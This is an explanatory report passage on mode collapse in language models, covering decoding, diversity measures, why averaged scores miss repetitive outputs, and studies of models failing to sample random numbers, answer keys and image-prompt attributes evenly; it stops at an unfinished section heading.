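# Do deployed AI systems concentrate their outputs on a few answers that ordinary evaluation misses?

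## Output distributions and the scores that summarise them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) on such models. The reply usually depends partly on chance, so the same request sent twice may get two different answers. A full description of how a system handles a request would therefore be its output distribution, a list of every possible output with its probability.

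Evaluators rarely try to recover a system's output distribution. They usually take one or a few outputs per request, score each separately and average the scores. A system could do well on such a test while giving nearly the same answer every time, even where many answers would be acceptable. Researchers call this mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines it as a model's outputs repeating or resembling one another more often than samples from the population they should represent.

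### From a prompt to a text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the process with an invented customer-support agent. The text so far reads "refund order please", and the model scores four possible next tokens: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. (A real model scores tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.) The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

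A procedure called the decoder then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Sampling uses a pseudo-random number to choose, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, the model scores all the candidates again, and the process repeats until the reply ends.

Temperature is a number by which the decoder divides every score before applying softmax. Hydari and Iqbal's four scores give these probabilities at three temperatures:

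| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest option and a high one spreads it out, but neither changes the ranking. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes top-p as keeping the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, and sharing all the probability among them. With temperature 1 and p at 0.9, top-p keeps the three likeliest actions in the table, because the first two add up to only 0.839. The three then have probabilities of about 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14, and the agent can no longer deny the request.

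Outsiders often cannot change these settings. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect ratings of words, reports that popular chat pages mostly hide them and that many commercial models are not fully predictable even at a temperature of 0. Software developers reach models through an application programming interface (API), which used to offer more control, but some newer models restrict it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature and top-p as no longer supported on Claude Opus 4.7, though Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still refer to non-default values of both on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For OpenAI's models, the evidence here comes from users of its developer forum. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one user quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows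 only the default of 1. A table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer) generally don't accept sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning effort is set to "none". On many current models, a tester therefore has to study whatever distribution the provider has chosen.

The scores come from training, which has two broad stages. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote. They then post-train it to follow instructions, suit human preferences or solve tasks that a program can check. Meta's Llama-2-13B is a base model, and Llama-2-13B-Chat is its post-trained version. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared such pairs and found fewer plausible next tokens in the post-trained models. They use this to explain why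 changing the decoding method makes less difference in post-trained models, since top-p has little left to remove.

### The model and the product

A user's message in a chat product is usually only one part of the text the model receives. The provider adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users seldom see. The product may also add retrieved documents, results from tools such as web search, and saved notes about the user. Routing software can decide which version of the model gets the request. All of these steps can change the output probabilities before any token is sampled.

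In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems between March and May 2026. They asked each question five times through the chat page and five times through the closest matching API. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and the gap reached 19 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Repeated runs also agreed with one another slightly more often through the API, 96.9% of the time against 94.8% through the chat page.

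Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat page. Adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden system prompts lowered agreement to near the chat page's level but barely changed the accuracy gap, and changing temperature or top-p had no significant effect on accuracy. The cause remains unclear, partly because nobody outside the companies can confirm that the API and the chat page used the same version of the model. They had also switched off memory, and tools where they could, so their figures leave out any difference those features make.

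A model's behaviour can differ between its API and its chat interface, and the difference can go in either direction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking, found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. An output distribution measured through an API is therefore only suggestive evidence about the chat app.

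When an assistant has memory, two people who type the same words no longer send it the same input. Suppose it always recommends one restaurant to Anna and another to Ben. The pooled recommendations look varied, though each person only ever sees one. Testers who use repeated sampling (sending the same input many times) therefore open a fresh session each time and keep the settings fixed.

### Outcomes and reference distributions

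Counting distinct texts is a poor way to measure variety. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens, and a chatty model may never repeat itself word for word. But "4", "You rolled a four!" and "The die lands on 4" all report the same roll. The useful unit is the outcome, which is what an output conveys regardless of wording, such as the number drawn, the product chosen or the idea expressed. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that convey it.

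Sorting outputs into distinct answers is trivial for die rolls. With laptop recommendations, someone has to decide whether two models from one manufacturer count as the same answer, and the decision is harder still for stories. Skobelev and colleagues allow for degrees of sameness by giving each pair of outputs a similarity between 0 and 1. This score can be based on whether the outputs belong to the same cluster, how close their meanings are in another model's representation, or, for computer programs, the structure of the code. Under either approach, a person chooses how to judge sameness, and a coarser standard will make any system look more repetitive.

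Concentration means that a few outcomes hold most of the probability, which is often appropriate. Asked "What is 7 times 8?", a good system puts all the probability on 56. Asked to roll a die, it should put one sixth on each face. A system that nearly always answers 4 does this task badly, even though 4 is a good reply to any single request. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) makes the point that whether variation is good or bad depends on the purpose of the task. Variation counts as error in factual answers and as creativity in brainstorming. Some cases fall in between. "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" has two correct answers, since the office changed hands that January.

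Researchers need a reference distribution to compare a system's outputs with before they can call concentration a fault. Sometimes the request determines that distribution, as in the die example. Otherwise, researchers can measure what people answer or what documents contain. Skobelev and colleagues use responses to large social surveys, among other sources. Researchers can also compare the model with an earlier version of itself, typically the base model before post-training. This isolates what training changed, but the base model's distribution isn't necessarily right. If variety drops, training may have damaged the model or removed nonsense.

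### Five measures

Suppose a request has five acceptable answers, and a system gives one with probability 0.80 and each of the other four with probability 0.05. The table compares this system with one that gives each answer with probability 0.20. In the formulas, p is the probability of each outcome, q is its probability under the reference distribution, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all outcomes.

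| Measure | Formula | Concentrated system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top share | largest p | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ p ln p | 0.78 | 1.61 |
| Effective number of outcomes | e raised to the entropy | 2.2 | 5 |
| Collision probability | Σ p² | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Total variation distance from an even split | ½ Σ \|p − q\| | 0.60 | 0 |

Top share is the probability of the most common outcome. Shannon entropy measures unpredictability. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads across outcomes. Its units mean little to most people, so it helps to convert it into an effective number, which is the number of equally likely outcomes that would be just as unpredictable. The concentrated system has five possible answers but an effective number of about 2.2. For the support agent's four actions, the effective number rises from 1.6 at temperature 0.5 to 2.6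 at temperature 1 and 3.4 at temperature 2.

Collision probability is the chance that two independent outputs to the same input have the same outcome. For the concentrated system, it is 0.80² plus four times 0.05², or 0.65. Nearly all of that comes from the top answer, so changes among the rare answers hardly affect it. Entropy gives those answers more weight. The two measures can also lead to different effective numbers of answers, which are both valid but not directly comparable. Skobelev and colleagues divide one by the collision probability, which gives 1.54 for this system, while the entropy-based number is 2.2.

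Published figures also differ in their unit. Yang and colleagues calculate an effective number for each token, average it over the length of a text, and call the result the branching factor. A model with twenty ways of phrasing a single idea can have a high branching factor even though its effective number of outcomes is 1.

Top share, entropy, effective number and collision probability all describe the shape of one distribution and ignore which answers hold the probability. A system that always calls heads and one that always calls tails both have a collision probability of 1, yet they never agree. Total variation distance distinguishes them because it compares the probabilities outcome by outcome. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, as with heads and tails. Skobelev and colleagues do, however, prove that if two distributions are close enough, their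 collision probabilities must be close too.

The 0.60 in the table depends on using the even split as the reference. If 80% of people also gave the first answer, the concentrated system might imitate them very well.

### What accuracy, ratings and win rates keep

Every answer in this example is acceptable, so the concentrated system and the even one both score 100% on accuracy, as would a system that gave the first answer every time. Accuracy measures the share of outputs that a marker accepts, regardless of which acceptable answer each output gives.

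A mean rating is the average score that people, or a model acting as judge, give to a system's outputs. A judge who gives a slogan 8 out of 10 has no way of knowing that the last fifty customers got the same slogan. A win rate is the share of comparisons a system wins when a judge sees one output from each of two systems and picks the better. This captures preferences that a marking scheme would miss, but each comparison still involves only one output from each system. Both are per-output metrics, which average separate judgements without comparing a system's outputs with one another, so they miss repetition.

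Repeated runs do not show how varied a system's answers are if the scoring records only whether each answer is right. Wang and colleagues ran every question five times and counted two runs as agreeing when both were right or both were wrong. Two different wrong answers therefore count as agreement, as would two different right ones. This measure suits their question, which was how reliable benchmark scores are, but their figures cannot be used to determine whether the chat page or the API gives more varied answers.

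### Choices made by decision systems

The same terms apply to software that makes or recommends choices, such as tools that screen job applicants or assistants that shop for their users. For such software, "concentrated" can mean several things, each of which requires different data.

A system may choose one option most of the time. If a shopping assistant sends 80% of its customers to one brand, pooling the choices across many customers will show this. Whether it is a fault depends on the reference distribution, since that brand may be the best buy for most of them.

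Several systems may also treat the same person alike. For example, ten employers might each use a screening tool that rejects 80% of applicants. If the tools' decisions were independent, about 11% of applicants would be rejected by all ten (0.8¹⁰). If the tools made identical decisions, 80% would be. Each employer sees the same rejection rate in both cases, so the difference shows only when each applicant's results are compared across employers.

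A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. A support agent that uses greedy decoding will look up the order every time it receives the same refund message, which is sensible if that is the right first step. An agent that escalates every case, whatever the customer wrote, has a worse problem. A fixed policy can still produce varied choices across a market. For example, a shopping assistant might always make the same pick for a given customer but still divide its customers evenly among twenty brands.

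## Why averages can hide concentration

Suppose an assistant can write three slogans for a shop, which judges would rate 8.0, 8.0 and 7.9 out of 10. Its mean rating is 8.0 if it always writes the first slogan or alternates between the first two, and 7.97 if it rotates evenly among all three. Varying the output never raises the mean above the best slogan's rating, and lowers it whenever the alternatives are even slightly worse.

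Every metric that averages per-output scores is linear in the output probabilities. If p(y) is the probability of output y and s(y) is its score, the average is Σ p(y) s(y). A system that answers 30% of requests as system A would and 70% as system B would therefore gets 0.3 times A's average plus 0.7 times B's. A mixture can't score higher than the better of its parts, so a system can reach the maximum by always giving one top-scoring answer. On a test with many requests, it can do this separately for each one. Accuracy is one example, with scores of 0 and 1. Win rate against a fixed opponent is another, with s(y) as the chance that output y beats the opponent's. Collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs are the same, is Σ p(y)², which isn't linear because it depends on pairs of outputs.

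### When the average becomes the training goal

Developers also train models on averages like these. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model gives each output a reward, and training adjusts the model to raise the average reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that if one output has the highest reward, a model that maximizes the average gives that output every time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that if several correct outputs share the top reward, any split among them is equally good. In that case, the objective allows the model to collapse onto one of them but doesn't require it.

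*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that training on average reward pushes a model towards a few outcomes even under ideal conditions, because each outcome's reward is weighted by how often the model already produces it. For example, a model might give one correct answer with probability 0.50, another correct answer with probability 0.25 and a wrong answer with probability 0.25. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.75. A basic training step changes each answer's softmax score in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average, which is 0.125 for the first answer and 0.0625 for the second. The first answer was already twice as likely as the second, and the step increases its lead even though both are equally good.

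Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal model then gives each output a probability proportional to p₀(y) × exp(s(y)/β), where p₀(y) is the output's probability under the starting model, s(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, but a weak penalty preserves variety only among outputs whose rewards are nearly equal. With β at 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies an output's odds against another by e⁵, or about 148.

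### Blindness in practice

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title term for cases where a system is failing but every measurement in use gives values that a healthy system would also produce. One of Bajaj's examples is mode collapse during reinforcement learning, where the reward improves and each output scores well, so no per-output metric shows the loss of variety. By Bajaj's definitions, this blindness would be "incidental", meaning that a suitable measurement exists but nobody has put it in place.

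Bajaj states the problem clearly but doesn't measure any collapse. The paper's closest thing to evidence is a case from Pandey (2026), *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, which Bajaj calls empirical but Pandey simulated. The simulation covers five weeks of 100 outputs each, drawn from 20 categories in the first two weeks, eight in the next two and three in the last. Pandey's diversity score, the number of categories in use divided by the number of outputs, falls from 0.200 to 0.030 while accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88. Pandey held accuracy there by design, so the example illustrates the argument but can't confirm it. Pandey also describes a real recommendation system that grew repetitive for a week or two while its accuracy measures looked healthy, but publishes no data from it.

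The simulation also shows how a measure of variety can mislead. In Pandey's results, normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its largest possible value, falls only from 0.965 to 0.867, while the effective number of outcomes calculated from the same figures falls from about 18 to 2.6. The 0.867 makes sense if the largest possible value is calculated from only the three categories still in use, so that it falls along with the variety.

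Researchers knew about the problem before chat assistants existed. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, observed that human ratings measure quality but miss a lack of diversity, since raters don't notice when a system copies sentences from its training data. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts human-written text, captures diversity but barely penalises a model that occasionally writes nonsense. They combined the two measures to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in telling human sentences from machine ones. Techniques that improved quality but reduced diversity made the machine's sentences easier to identify.

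### Coarse categories

An evaluator who compares whole distributions can still miss concentration by grouping outputs too coarsely. Suppose a travel assistant should recommend each of 100 towns equally often, 50 in the north and 50 in the south, but it recommends one northern town half the time and one southern town the other half. An evaluator who records only the region finds a 50–50 split and a total variation distance of 0 from the target.

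Each of the two favourite towns has 0.49 too much probability, and each of the other 98 has 0.01 too little. The distance over towns is therefore ½ × (2 × 0.49 + 98 × 0.01), or 0.98. The effective number of towns is 2 instead of 100.

Merging categories can reduce the total variation distance between two distributions but can't increase it. So if they differ over regions, they differ at least as much over the towns in those regions. But they can match over regions and still differ greatly over towns.

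### Pooled prompts

Pooling answers to different prompts can also hide concentration, as with the earlier assistant that always sends Anna to one restaurant and Ben to another. Suppose a system has one fixed answer to each of 100 prompts, and no two prompts share an answer. Someone who sends each prompt once and pools the replies will see 100 different answers.

Let X be the prompt and Y the answer. The entropy of the pooled answers then splits into two parts:

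H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

H(Y|X) is the entropy of the answers to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. The mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much knowing the prompt narrows down the answer. The table compares three systems that each produce 100 answers equally often overall.

| System | H(Y) | I(X;Y) | H(Y\|X) | Effective number of answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer per prompt | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 | 1 |
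| Ten equally likely answers per prompt | 4.61 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Any of the 100 answers to any prompt | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 | 100 |

The pooled entropy is the same for all three systems. The last system is no better than the first for most purposes, since it ignores what the user asked. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to send the same prompt more than once, because a single reply per prompt gives no information about H(Y|X), the entropy of the replies given the prompt.

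### Repeated attempts at a problem

Programming and mathematics benchmarks often use repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first model's pass@10 is also 0.5, but the second fails a problem only if all ten attempts fail, so its pass@10 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999.

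The ranking of two models can even reverse when they get more attempts at each problem. An appendix to *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical test with three problems. One set of attempts has success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first has a pass@1 of 53% and the second 13%. With 20 attempts per problem, the first rises to 67% and the second to 84%, because even 20 attempts will rarely solve a problem with a success rate of 0.001.

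Evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, generated n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones and calculated

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 20 attempts of which 3 are correct, it gives a pass@10 of 0.895. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.15 and calculate 1 − 0.85¹⁰, which gives 0.803. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low.

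The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n, the number of attempts, should be reasonably large relative to k. It criticises evaluations that count the test cases run on a single program as separate attempts. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem and values of k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. For one smaller version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of attempts at high temperatures.

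Pass@k therefore detects some of the concentration that accuracy misses, so researchers use it to study how reinforcement learning changes a model. But it still measures only correctness, so a model that always writes the same correct program and one that writes a hundred different correct programs both have a pass@k of 1.

### Judges with limited capacity

Theory from image generation suggests that a more discerning judge would not solve the problem. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network, the generator, makes images, and another, the discriminator, scores each image on how real it looks. Training succeeds by its own standard when the discriminator can no longer tell generated images from real ones.

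In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that a generator can reach this point with a limited number of images. Their argument considers a generator that produces only m real images, chosen at random, each equally often. For any one discriminator, the average score over those m images will probably be close to the average over all real images, much as an opinion poll comes close to the national figure. A discriminator with p parameters (adjustable numbers) can take only a limited number of meaningfully different forms, so if m is large enough, the averages will be close for all of them at once. Leaving out logarithmic factors, m has to be about p/ε², where ε is the largest gap allowed between the averages. Giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because its capacity limits what it can detect.

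A fixed set of tests can miss concentration for the same reason. Suppose evaluators score a system's replies to a request on 1,000 checks, each from 0 to 1, and compare the average on each check with the average for human replies. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees that some list of about 1,520 human replies would come within 0.05 of the human average on every check. A system that only picked replies at random from this list would therefore pass, even if people write billions of different replies.

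A list of 1,520 replies would be ample for many purposes, so this result doesn't imply extreme repetition, but it limits what we can conclude from a good match. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a measured distance may be small because the match is real or because the test is too weak to detect a difference.

### Counting repeats

Evaluators can get around this limit by comparing outputs with one another. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, based a test on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday. If a system has N equally likely outcomes, the chance of at least one repeat in n independent draws is approximately

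1 − exp(−n(n−1) / 2N)

Fifty draws contain 1,225 pairs. At least two of the draws match about 71% of the time if there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes, but only about 1% of the time if there are 100,000.

Arora and Zhang generated batches of images, used software to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and checked those pairs by eye for duplicates. If batches of s images contain a duplicate about half the time, the generator can probably produce only around s² distinct images. For DCGAN, a well-known design that they trained on celebrity faces, batches of about 400 were enough, which suggests fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. Another design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million. For a third system, which made small pictures of animals and vehicles, the required batch size ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. The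 duplicated pictures didn't closely match any training image, so memorisation doesn't explain the repeats.

A system that can produce a huge number of different outputs may still repeat itself. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws evenly from a huge number of others. Twenty draws would include that image at least twice about 61% of the time. Repeats measure collision probability, the chance that two draws match, rather than the number of possible outputs, because the expected number of matching pairs is the total number of pairs multiplied by that probability.

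Counting matching pairs is also an efficient way to test whether a system chooses evenly among N outcomes. An even split has the lowest possible collision probability, 1/N, and any departure from it raises that probability. In *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016) proved that a test that rejects the even split when the number of matching pairs exceeds a threshold requires on the order of √N/ε² draws, where ε is the distance from an even split that it should detect. Earlier work had shown that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A hundred times as many outcomes therefore require only ten times as many draws, but detecting a distance half as large requires four times as many. The same scaling applies to tests against any fully specified distribution, such as that of a loaded die with known odds.

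The constant factor can be very large. Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantee a correct verdict at least three times in four with 3,200 × √N/ε² draws, where ε is the summed absolute difference, or twice the total variation distance. For 100 outcomes and a total variation distance of 0.25, √N/ε² is 40, but the guarantee requires 128,000 draws. The proof covers the worst case, so an auditor can simulate the case at hand for a more realistic figure. Severe concentration shows up in far fewer draws. Ten recommendations from the travel assistant contain 45 pairs, of which about 22 would match on average, compared with 0.45 if it chose evenly among the 100 towns.

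### Outcomes that have not appeared

A sample can also be used to estimate the total probability of the outcomes missing from it. The statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing developed a way to do this while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The Good-Turing estimate is the number of outcomes that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If 50 draws include 20 outcomes that appeared once, the chance that the next draw will be something new is about 40%. This is because a draw's outcome is missing from the other 49 draws only if it appeared once, so 20 of the 50 draws would have been new if they had come last.

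Statisticians call this unseen probability the missing mass. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the estimate between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n for n draws. The typical error is therefore at most about 0.11 with 50 draws and 0.025 with 1,000. These errors can be large relative to a very small missing mass. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator's relative error shrinks to zero for every possible distribution.

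The same missing mass can also be shared by few or many unseen outcomes. Suppose a system gives one answer 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% might all go to a second answer or be divided among a million others. In either case, 100 draws have about a 90% chance of containing only the main answer, and a sample like that can't be used to tell the cases apart. Yet the support size, which is the number of outcomes with any probability, is 2 in the first case and 1,000,001 in the second. The effective number of outcomes is a better target for measurement because it is much less sensitive to such rare answers. It is about 1.01 in the first case and 1.02 in the second.

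### From possibility to evidence

The theory shows that concentration can go undetected, but not how often it occurs. Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator can fail to detect that a generator produces only a limited set of images. Arora and Zhang then counted duplicates among generated images to find out whether ordinary training produces such generators. Their results concern image generators from 2017, which learned from a discriminator, whereas a base language model learns to predict the next token. Reinforcement learning optimises an average, but the outcome depends on the starting model, the rewards, any penalty for moving away from that model, and when training stops.

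## Requests with a known correct distribution: random numbers, passwords and answer keys

Some requests have a known correct distribution. In simulated die rolls, each face should be equally likely, and so should every string of a given length when a user asks for a random password. An evaluator can judge a system on these requests without surveying people or finding an earlier version of the model, and can calculate how much deviation to expect from chance.

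### A thousand numbers, requested in two ways

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw from 15 probability distributions without external tools. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off. The distributions ranged from a weighted coin, which gives 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, to less familiar ones such as the Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. For each distribution, each model wrote 1,000 values in one reply and answered 1,000 separate calls for one value each.

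For distributions over whole numbers, Zhao and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares how often each value appeared with how often it should have. For continuous distributions, they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the model's values with 1,000 values from ordinary random-number software. For every possible number, the test calculates the share of each set at or below that number, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. A model failed a test if a correct sampler would have less than a 1% chance of deviating at least as much. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with 1,000 values in each set, that means a gap of more than about 0.073. A correct sampler would therefore usually pass all 15 tests.

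When the models wrote all the values in one reply, their median pass rate was 7%, or one distribution in 15. GPT-4o did best with six, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed two, and three models passed none. In separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the weighted coin.

A pass rate doesn't show how badly a model failed, so Zhao and colleagues also report the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's values would have to move to match the target. For the weighted coin, this is the gap between the model's share of 1s and the target's. Gemini 3 Pro's distance was 0.04 in the single reply, a mild failure, and 0.32 in separate calls. Four other models also had a distance of 0.32 in separate calls. A system that always answered 1, the likelier value, would score about 0.30, give or take some error in the comparison sample, so these five models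 probably answered 1 nearly every time. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, GPT-4o's distance rose from 0.02 in one reply to 0.16 in separate calls, compared with 0.25 for a system that always answered 0.5.

A more lenient test, *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), produced similar results. It sent each of 448 tasks to every model in 100 separate calls. Some tasks name a distribution. Others describe a situation, such as an inspector counting failures among six components, show a short program with random output, or request a list in shuffled order. A model failed a task only if its answers deviated from the correct distribution by an amount that a correct sampler would reach less than once in 10,000 tries, a gap of about 0.22. No model passed more than 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15.18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%, while Qwen-3.5-2B, a much smaller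 open model, passed 17.67%. The models ran with reasoning switched off, and switching it on raised scores somewhat.

Changing the decoder settings doesn't help much either. Zhao and colleagues repeated the separate calls for GPT-4o and Gemma 3 at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and top-p values from 0.9 to 1, and found only one pass across all those settings. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) used the token probabilities of open models to calculate the probability of every answer to a request for a random integer, instead of drawing samples. When the reply already began with "Answer: ", the post-trained version of gemma-3-4b put a probability of 1.000 on the number 17 for the range 1 to 30. Across the models, a top-p of 0.95 added a median of only 0.035 to the total variation distance from an even split. The concentration is therefore already in the model's probabilities before decoding,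 and it was greater after post-training in all 15 pairs of models Ansari compared.

The most likely number is also often the same across models. Ansari tested 33 combinations of post-trained model and prompt format. For the range 1 to 5, the number 3 was the most likely answer in 30 combinations, and for 1 to 10, the number 7 was the most likely in 28. The combinations agreed much less for 1 to 100, where 42 was most often the top answer, but in no more than 42% of combinations.

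### Why a list comes out more even

Each separate call starts from the same text, so the model has the same output distribution every time. If that distribution puts most of its probability on 7, a thousand calls will produce mostly 7s. When the model writes a list of numbers in one response, the probabilities for each new number also depend on the numbers already in the list. After several 7s, other digits can become more likely, which makes the counts of each digit more even.

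This correction distorts the order of the values. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a study led from Google DeepMind, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 random digits in one reply and found lists that repeated themselves every ten values. A chi-square test on the totals can't detect this, because a list that ran from 0 to 9 a hundred times would match the expected counts exactly, though anyone could predict the next digit. Some of the passes in single replies may therefore overstate how random the models' outputs are. When Gu and colleagues requested many lists, the first and second values did not follow the target distribution, probably because there was little or no earlier text to correct against.

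They also tried a method between the two, requesting one value per call but including earlier values in the prompt. When the prompt listed all earlier values, the digits were fairly evenly distributed, although each tended to differ from the one before it. When the prompt listed only the last value, the output alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2.

Zhao and colleagues claim that accuracy falls as the number of draws grows, both in lists and in separate calls. This is plausible for lists, where small errors can build up over a long text, but hard to accept for separate calls. If the calls are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected distance from the target can shrink or level off with more calls, but it can't grow. The slight rise in distance they observed must have been chance, a change in the service during the test, or some other departure from independence.

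The separate calls better show how a deployed assistant behaves, because customers who each want one random number will ask in separate sessions. A researcher who wants invented data may instead ask for a list in one session.

### Answer keys and image prompts

Zhao and colleagues then tried two practical tasks on six of the models. In one, each model wrote 1,000 medical exam questions, one per call, with instructions to distribute the correct answers evenly among options A to D. All six failed the chi-square test. GPT-OSS-120B made C the correct answer 54.6% of the time and A only 4.5% of the time, while GPT-4o chose B for 46.8% and D for 5.5%. A student who always chose C would score 54.6% on GPT-OSS-120B's 1,000 questions, even if a doctor had checked each question and found no errors.

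The instruction was slightly odd because it described a property of a whole exam to a model that was writing one question. The other task was less ambiguous. Each model wrote 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat for an image generator, again one per call. The prompt specified gender and ethnicity percentages from the US census, an average height of 169 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and seven equally likely coat colours, with each attribute to be drawn independently.

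| Model | Male | Hispanic | Standard deviation of height | Most common coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 20.0% | 10 cm | 14.3% each |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 0.0% | 3.0 cm | Green, 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.4% | 6.0% | 5.6 cm | Green, 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3% | 27.1% | 3.9 cm | Red, 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.7% | 6.5% | 0.9 cm | Green, 96% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.8% | 42.9% | 1.5 cm | Green, 55% |
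| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 10.3% | 3.9 cm | Red, 54% |

The models had different demographic biases, with GPT-4o describing mostly men and Llama 4 Scout almost only women, but all of them varied height too little. Every model's average height was within 4 cm of the target, so an evaluator who checked only the average would probably miss that hardly anyone described was tall or short.

The prompt included an example, a Hispanic woman of 165 cm in a blue coat, which may have influenced some of these figures, but it can't easily explain why GPT-4o described no Hispanic people or why Llama 3.3 described nearly everyone as wearing green. Zhao and colleagues also asked five of the models for one attribute at a time. Only one of the 20 results passed, DeepSeek-V3.2's gender split of 51.9% male. For four of the five models, the gender split was more extreme when gender was the only attribute requested.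 GPT-OSS-120B, for example, went from 78.7% women to 99.8%.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

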